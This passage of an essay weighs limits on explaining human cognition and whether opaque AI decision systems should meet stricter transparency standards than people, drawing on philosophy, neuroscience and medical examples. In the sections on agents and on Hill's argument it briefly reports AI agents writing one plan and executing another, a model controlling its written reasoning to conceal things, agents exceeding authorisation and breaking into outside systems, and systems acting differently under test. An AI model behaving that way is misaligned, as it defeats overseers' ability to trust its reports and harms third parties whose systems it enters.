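Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that the argument might show at most that, if we are machines, we can't know which machine we are. But this would limit only what we can prove mathematically. Neuroscientists could still have excellent evidence that a certain program describes human reasoning.

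### Concepts we might be unable to form

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued for cognitive closure, which means that a mind's concept-forming powers cannot reach the true theory of some subject. Just as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, he thought, humans cannot form the concept that would explain how brains produce consciousness. His argument is about making something intelligible, and it applies to a whole community of scientists as well as to one person:

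1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of that property only through introspection or through observing the brain.
3. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Observation shows us the brain as an object in space, and theories built on such observations introduce only more properties of that sort, none of which could explain consciousness.
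5. Therefore, the property is closed to us.

The fourth step is the weakest. Scientists have often introduced concepts that differ greatly from anything they observe, such as quantum fields, because those concepts explained the observations. Owen Flanagan made this objection in the early 1990s. McGinn would have to show that no future concept of this kind could explain consciousness, and the failure of existing concepts is only modest evidence for that.

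Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with the monkey. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas humans do understand questions about consciousness and can use language to build an unlimited number of new thoughts from old ones. This makes closure less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since someone can understand a question and be unable to grasp its answer. For example, a child can ask why the sky is blue long before being able to follow the explanation.

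Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguished between developing a true theory of consciousness and finding it intuitive, which McGinn had conflated. People might write down and test such a theory without ever finding it intuitive, as many physicists say of quantum mechanics. If so, the limit would be on the feeling of understanding rather than on science.

*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) makes a related conjecture that extends to machines. It argues that any system that can represent the signals it receives will be unable to explain the basic elements of its representations using concepts built from those elements. The paper compares this limit to Gödel's theorem, but the comparison is only an analogy. A system can use concepts that depend on its senses to describe how those senses work, much as a physiologist uses sight to study the eye.

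McGinn's argument concerns consciousness. Even if he is right, it gives no reason to think that we cannot understand how people remember, perceive distance or choose between two loan applicants.

### Wiring maps from worm to mouse

The usual form of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Researchers have used the map to explain particular behaviours. Martin Chalfie and colleagues, for example, killed selected neurons with a laser and worked out which ones make the worm back away from a touch. But forty years later, nobody can fully explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

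Part of the reason is that a wiring map doesn't directly show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and both can change with the worm's state. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to.

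The worm's nervous system is still hard to understand, even though it is far simpler than ours and the people studying it are not part of it. Neither Hayek's argument nor Breuer's theorem can explain this difficulty, so the obstacles must be practical ones, such as missing measurements. The human brain presents the same obstacles on a far larger scale, so our present ignorance of it is poor evidence for a limit in principle on human self-understanding.

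In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a larger map, showing the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Computers traced the cells in microscope images, and hundreds of scientists and volunteers corrected the results, which was more work than one person could do. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simplified simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

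In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. That is a tiny part of a mouse's brain, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The project shows that researchers can link wiring to function in part of a brain, but it doesn't show whether the approach will ever work for a whole human brain.

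### Predicting people without explaining them

Centaur, the model that Bowers criticised for its inhuman memory for digits, is based on behaviour instead of wiring. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It could predict the choices of participants who were not in its training data, even when the researchers changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

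Critics object that this replaces one system we don't understand with another. Centaur has billions of weights, and nobody can say in detail how they produce its predictions. It may not even use the information people use. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always choose the letter J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original task. A person who understood the instruction would have chosen J. Centaur may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices.

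Binz and colleagues present their model, Centaur, partly as a tool for finding explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. A different language model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In many of them, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both the number of good ratings and the best expert's rating was easy to understand and predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

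This seems to me the best answer to the critics, though it rests on one rather simple task. Centaur's predictions showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable, and so where a simpler explanation still fell short. The predictions alone are no more an explanation than the forecast of MacKay's silent observer would be. Centaur is also a very modest version of the machine Hayek imagined, because it predicts choices in experiments but doesn't reproduce the brain's action.

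### Which limits are proved

Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. It is also provably impossible to announce a correct prediction to someone who will always do the opposite. Both limits apply to computers as well as people. For example, a language model that monitored its own activity could not distinguish all the present states of the computer running it. Engineers can examine that computer from outside, and in principle scientists can do the same for a person. In practice, engineers have much better access because of the instruments available and the ethical limits on studying people.

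Hayek's absolute limit is a conjecture, since his argument for it fails. McGinn's limit is also a conjecture. It is the only one that might apply to humans alone, because it depends on which concepts human minds can form. A different kind of mind might have the concept we lack, just as humans have the concept of an electron and monkeys do not. But McGinn gives no reason to expect that such a mind could explain the answer to us.

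None of these results prevents a scientific community from discovering the principles of human cognition, or from explaining a particular choice in as much detail as anyone is likely to need, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed. The human brain may have no description short enough for people to follow. In that case, people might be able to predict much of what it does with the help of machines and still not understand parts of it.

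## Whether a stricter standard for machines is justified

Nobody can fully explain what happens in a loan officer's brain during a decision, yet banks let loan officers decide. Some philosophers conclude that opaque machines should be acceptable too, as long as they are no more opaque than people. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and mentions that others have traced a version of it to Alan Turing.

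The best-known version comes from John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives their argument two premises:

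1. An opaque AI system is no less transparent than a person who makes the same kind of decision.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from the system.
3. Therefore, the demand is a mistake.

The first premise is supported by the way people act on hunches and often give reasons afterwards that do not match how they decided. The second rests on the idea that if a certain degree of transparency is enough to let a person decide, it should be enough for a machine.

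Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to give explanations, but of the kind people give one another, which cite beliefs and aims instead of the system's "architectural innards". In later work, which Peters quotes, Zerilli proposed that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. The bank could then simply tell the decorator that his income was too irregular, if that explanation let people predict the network's scores for similar files as well as the officer's remarks let them predict the officer's choices.

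### Reasons as commitments

Peters attacks the first premise. He accepts that people are often wrong about why they decided something, but argues that stating a reason changes what they do next. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and the next day defends hiring someone with none, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People expect such criticism, so they tend to make their later conduct fit the reasons they have given. A reason that was false of the first decision can therefore become true of later ones, a process philosophers call mindshaping.

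Some evidence comes from follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs, in which participants who chose again between the same two faces kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had answered a question on a political policy. Many did not notice and argued for the view opposite to the one they had originally given. The change in attitude could last at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

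The software that Peters has in mind works differently. A hospital or bank uses one program to decide and a second to explain. A popular explaining program, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a file, records how the first program scores each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses weights $w$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2$$

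Here $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the score the deciding program gives it, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME keeps only a few weights and reports the features they belong to, for example "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The deciding program never receives this list. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explainer cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation stays false until a programmer notices. A person who had cited age would feel some pressure to start using it in their predictions.

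This pressure adds a cause to later decisions without removing the others. The officer who cites steady income can resolve to look harder at incomes, but cannot resolve to ignore the applicant's street without knowing that it influenced the decision. Similarly, a judge who cites age may begin to weigh age and still be swayed by ethnicity. The pressure also does not help the person who asked, because the explanation they received is still false.

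Peters infers that people's stated reasons are fairly reliable because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But the decorator sees only his own file, and he would need to see dozens of others to catch the officer in an inconsistency. The rarity of such accusations is therefore weak evidence that stated reasons are reliable.

However, he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, most often in fields such as medicine and law where colleagues check one another. He grants that machines might still be more transparent or accurate overall. His argument refutes the view that people are never more transparent than machines, but it is less effective against Zerilli and colleagues, who say that AI does a little worse in some respects and better in others.

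Peters also argues that an expert's intuition may have begun as explicit reasoning. A radiologist who sees at a glance that a shadow is harmless may have learned the criteria from a textbook and since forgotten them. Good reasons shaped the judgement, even though it is now opaque. He admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way. A network trained on radiologists' diagnoses also inherits something from their reasoning, although nobody chose which parts.

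### Institutions that check reasons

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replied that people reason badly alone, but that courts, hospitals and ministries have rules and procedures that catch some of their mistakes. He thinks the law should require organisations that automate important decisions to be able to explain and justify them.

*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor, whose clients often follow advice without hearing all the reasons for it. This is reasonable because the solicitor answers to a profession and must be ready to justify the advice if asked. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that social norms can explain a decision even when the person who made it cannot. If every branch of a bank avoids lending in a certain district, a regulator may learn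 more from that custom than from a loan officer's own account.

These are real advantages, but most of them belong to the institution. A bank can let a senior officer overturn the network's score, and a regulator can test the network on altered files more thoroughly than it could test the officer. But the institution cannot cross-examine a program that only outputs a number. So Maclure's point counts against a bank that installs such a program and removes the old checks, but much less against one that keeps them and adds new ones.

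### Systems that state a plan and then act on it

Peters assumed that the program that explains has no influence on the program that decides. Many AI agents in 2026 do not work this way, because a single language model writes a plan and then continues from its own text. An agent sorting loan applications might write "do not reject anyone for irregular income alone". That sentence stays in the text the agent works from and can affect how it treats the next fifty files, which is the feedback Peters said was missing.

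The resemblance to a human commitment is partial. Colleagues can remind the officer of something said last month, but a model usually starts a new session without the earlier text unless a developer has stored it. A model also has no reputation to protect from one case to the next, although developers can penalise inconsistency during training. An agent can write one plan and carry out another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning, which is a reason for caution whenever a system might have an incentive to conceal something.

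On the other hand, engineers can enforce a machine's stated plan in ways that nobody could impose on an officer, such as having a separate program block every action the plan does not mention. The bank can also check the machine's stated reason directly, by asking for it once and then submitting, in fresh sessions, a hundred new files whose outcomes the reason should determine. It could give officers the same files. No published study seems to compare people and current agents in this way, so it is unknown whose stated reasons are the better guide to later decisions. Peters's contrast still holds for a scoring program with a separate explainer, but for agents that plan in writing it now has to be tested system by system.

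### Whether the hidden part is safe

Hill disputes only the second premise. Even if people and machines are equally opaque, it can still matter what their hidden processes are likely to do. Human brains evolved slowly, in similar environments, and we have long experience of what they produce, while AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. Hill concludes that the hidden processes in people are more stable, uniform and safe, and that this justifies asking for more transparency from machines.

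His extreme example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips. No person given the job of making paper clips would do that, however little we know about their brain. His everyday example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an AI system may find new ways to discriminate that nobody thinks to look for.

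Hill says that if new kinds of people developed as fast and as variously as AI systems, and might care as little about us, we should not entrust decisions to them either. So he does not treat humanity itself as the relevant difference. His standard is stricter for machines, but it is not a double standard, because the difference he names bears directly on the complaint.

Events in 2026 support him on AI agents. In several incidents, agents built by leading laboratories went beyond what their developers had authorised, and some broke into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents support his view much less for a program that can only give a scan a score.

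Uniformity is a more doubtful advantage. People's hidden processes may be more alike than those of machines, but two bank officers may still judge the same file differently, whereas copies of one network will normally give it the same score in every branch. A bank that installs a single network therefore gets more uniform decisions, including uniform mistakes. A bias that all officers share is also harder to notice, since a second opinion will confirm it.

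Danger is also a reason to want evidence of safety, and transparency is only one source of that evidence. A bank may learn more about a loan-scoring program by testing it on a hundred thousand files than by reading an account of its weights. Tests are less helpful when a failure is very rare and very harmful, or when a system may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Hill's argument justifies a stricter standard for safety in general, but a stricter standard for transparency mainly in those cases.

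Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a higher standard in 2022 on different grounds. They argued that when a technical detail makes an artefact malfunction, people need an explanation of its design to understand what went wrong. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 illustrate this. "The software believed the plane was about to stall" explains why it pushed the nose down, but engineers who wanted to prevent another crash needed to know that it relied on a single sensor, which had failed. The same holds for automated cars and for any system that harms one group of people because of a quirk in its data, which the system's stated aim will not reveal.

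We apply the same standard to people when we suspect a malfunction. If a careful driver suddenly swerves off the road, doctors look for a stroke rather than explaining the swerve only by what the driver wanted. Design explanations are more useful for machines because engineers can repair the faulty part and every copy of it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing it, the possible reason that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. Even if a scanner could read the officer's motives, the bank would need a very good reason to use it, whereas it can inspect its own network without one. This would justify demanding more access to machines, but it gives no reason to believe the officer's explanation more readily.

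### What a decision-maker owes

The arguments so far concern whether transparency leads to better or safer decisions. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that a decision-maker owes due consideration to the people a decision affects, whatever its results. This means, roughly, basing the decision on facts that bear on it and taking proper care over how those facts count. They think that relying on an opaque system can breach this duty.

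A teacher might mark essays by their length because she has found that length predicts their quality very well. A pupil who got the right mark could still complain that she had not considered his essay. A bank that relies on a score without knowing what the score depends on cannot tell whether it is in the same position as the teacher.

This duty falls on people and banks, so it does not set one standard for humans and another for machines. An officer who turns down the decorator on a hunch breaks it too. A defender of the equal opacity argument can reply that officers do this all the time and we tolerate it. But our tolerance of a wrong does not show that we should automate it, and could equally be a reason to ask more of officers.

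Deciding how much the bank has to know is harder. Requiring perfect knowledge would rule out nearly every human decision as well. It is more reasonable to require evidence that the main influences on the score are relevant and that certain irrelevant ones, such as the applicant's street, are not among them. The bank can get this evidence by altering details in applicants' files and checking how the score changes, without a full account of the network.

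*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by a similar argument. It argues that opaque decisions can threaten the autonomy of the people they affect, even when the algorithm performs excellently and its results are open to negotiation. Since the threat is the same whether a person or a machine decides, transparency can be demanded without holding machines to a stricter standard.

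### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on evidence that patients who take the drug do better. London held that an AI system should have to pass careful tests of its accuracy, and that a doctor who rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it may harm patients.

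*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend over six years. It describes London as a figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

The comparison with drugs counts against some AI systems. In a good drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random and see who recovers. A system whose predictions have only been checked against old records has passed a much easier test. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals treated such patients more intensively. If a hospital had relied on the prediction and sent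 them home, they might have died. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

London can answer that a proper trial would have exposed the danger, and that is probably right. But the readable rule exposed it before anyone was at risk. Explanations therefore help identify what a trial should look for, even if good trial results can later make up for their absence.

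### Explanations made after the fact

Many hospitals that want both accuracy and explanations use programs like LIME, or saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the network did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, so nobody would need the model. She prefers models that people can read from the start, and thinks they are not always less accurate. Her point about faithfulness holds for an explanation of everything a model does, but an explanation of one decision can be true and still leave out whatever made no difference to that decision.

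The evidence against post hoc explanations is considerable. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports studies in which explanation programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks, in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones, and in which people given explanations sometimes did worse than people without them.

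They still defend these explanations. Julian Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw a saliency map with the system's output than when they saw the output alone. The maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is a kind of causal understanding.

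Hatherley and colleagues also draw on the equal opacity argument, pointing out that doctors rely on human explanations even though these too are often biased and breed overconfidence. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects after-the-fact explanations merely for being approximate. It does not help a hospital decide whether to use a particular map, since the results are mixed. The hospital has to measure how its own doctors perform with and without the map.

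### Why the decision is correct

Faithfulness may also be the wrong thing to ask for. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live the six months until her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor would have suggested chemotherapy, but an algorithm with a better record than doctors recommends only relieving her symptoms, and nobody can tell her why. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause terrible side effects, or that it would not keep her alive until the birth. Alice might accept the second reason but not the first.

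Alice lacks a justification, an account that connects the recommendation to what she cares about. A list of the network's most heavily weighted inputs would not provide one. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose a second program, trained partly on moral philosophy, that would support the recommendation with arguments that patient and doctor could check. They say that trusting a reliable source is not enough. A doctor who has known Alice for thirty years and decides correctly for her without discussing it is still being paternalistic.

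In 2026, Muralidharan and Savulescu went further and argued that a justification makes transparency unnecessary. Networks usually rely on proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go with what matters. In a case they discuss, an American health program used a patient's expected costs as a proxy for medical need. Someone could know exactly how the program calculated costs without knowing whether costs were the right proxy. But Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had to learn what the program predicted before they could explain, in 2019, why it underestimated the needs of black patients, who had cost less than equally sick white patients. Transparency therefore helped critics find the problem, even though it could not by itself establish whether the program was justified.

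Muralidharan and Savulescu raise a serious objection to their own view. Suppose a lending program is racist, and a second program writes a sensible justification for each result. The justification for rejecting a black applicant with a credit score of 680 is that the bank requires 720, while similar white applicants are rejected only with scores around 660. Either threshold would be reasonable, so a banker who sees one case at a time finds nothing wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that regular audits would reveal the contradictions between the stated reasons, and that even transparent systems need such audits.

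That reply works for the bank as a whole but does not help the applicant, who may spend a year raising his score to 720 and fail again. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect the human banker to take the stated reason seriously and overrule the program, but the studies of overreliance on machines give some reason to doubt that bankers will. To learn what would change the decision, the applicant needs an explanation that passes the interventionist test, whether it comes from the officer or the network.

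### One scan, two readers

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor or a more accurate but opaque system should read its chest X-rays. Take 2,000 patients, of whom 200 have a tumour, with invented numbers throughout. The doctor finds 160 of the tumours and wrongly flags 180 healthy patients. The system finds 180 and wrongly flags 90. If their mistakes are independent of each other, the hospital can expect these results:

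| Doctor | System | Patients with a tumour | Patients without | Chance of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 144 | 9 | 94% |
| Clears | Flags | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| Flags | Clears | 16 | 171 | 9% |
| Clears | Clears | 4 | 1,539 | 0.3% |

The positions lead to different advice:

| Position | Advice to the hospital |
|---|---|
| Zerilli and colleagues | Use the system if its stated reasons predict its readings as well as the doctor's reasons predict hers. |
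| Peters | Tell patients that the system's explanation, unlike the doctor's, does not commit it to anything. |
| Maclure | Use it only if the hospital can explain and justify the results to patients. |
| Hill | Ask for more transparency than from the doctor, because the system may fail in unfamiliar ways. |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Make sure engineers can examine the design when something goes wrong. |
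| Grant, Behrends and Basl | Find out whether the readings depend on signs of disease. |
| London | Use it if careful tests confirm that it is more accurate. |
| Hatherley and colleagues | Give the doctor saliency maps, together with training and information about the system's weaknesses. |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Give patients reasons for the treatment that they can compare with their own values. |

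A hospital could follow most of this advice at once by testing the system, training its doctors, keeping the design open to engineers and talking to its patients. Grant, Behrends and Basl's question also has practical value, because checking what the readings depend on would protect patients as well as respect them. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. The network did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

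The positions differ when the doctor clears a scan and the system flags it. Muralidharan and Savulescu think the system's general record gives the doctor little guidance in such a case, because she cannot tell whether this is one of its mistakes. But the hospital can count how past disagreements turned out. In the example, 31 per cent of such patients have a tumour. That risk is easily high enough to justify a more detailed scan, as London would advise, but far too low to justify removing part of a lung.

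An explanation can improve on this figure if it looks convincing more often when the system is right. Suppose the doctor finds the saliency map convincing for 80 per cent of the real tumours in this group and 40 per cent of the false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a convincing map multiplies the odds by 2:

$$\frac{36}{81} \times \frac{0.8}{0.4} = \frac{72}{81}$$

After a convincing map, the chance of a tumour rises from 31 to 47 per cent. After an unconvincing one, it falls to 13 per cent. If the maps look equally convincing whether the system is right or wrong, the chance stays at 31 per cent and the map only makes the doctor feel better informed. The map does not have to be faithful to the network's process to help the doctor judge whether the system is right.

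The hospital can test the doctor's explanation in the same way. When she says that the shadow is an old scar, her remark is useful to the extent that she says such things more often about scars than about tumours, and the hospital can check its records to see whether she does. The next decision is whether to operate. If the tumour is real but slow-growing, neither the accuracy of the reading nor the best account of how the network produced it is enough to establish whether the operation is worth the risk to the patient. The patient is entitled to a reason for that decision, whether a doctor or a machine read the scan.
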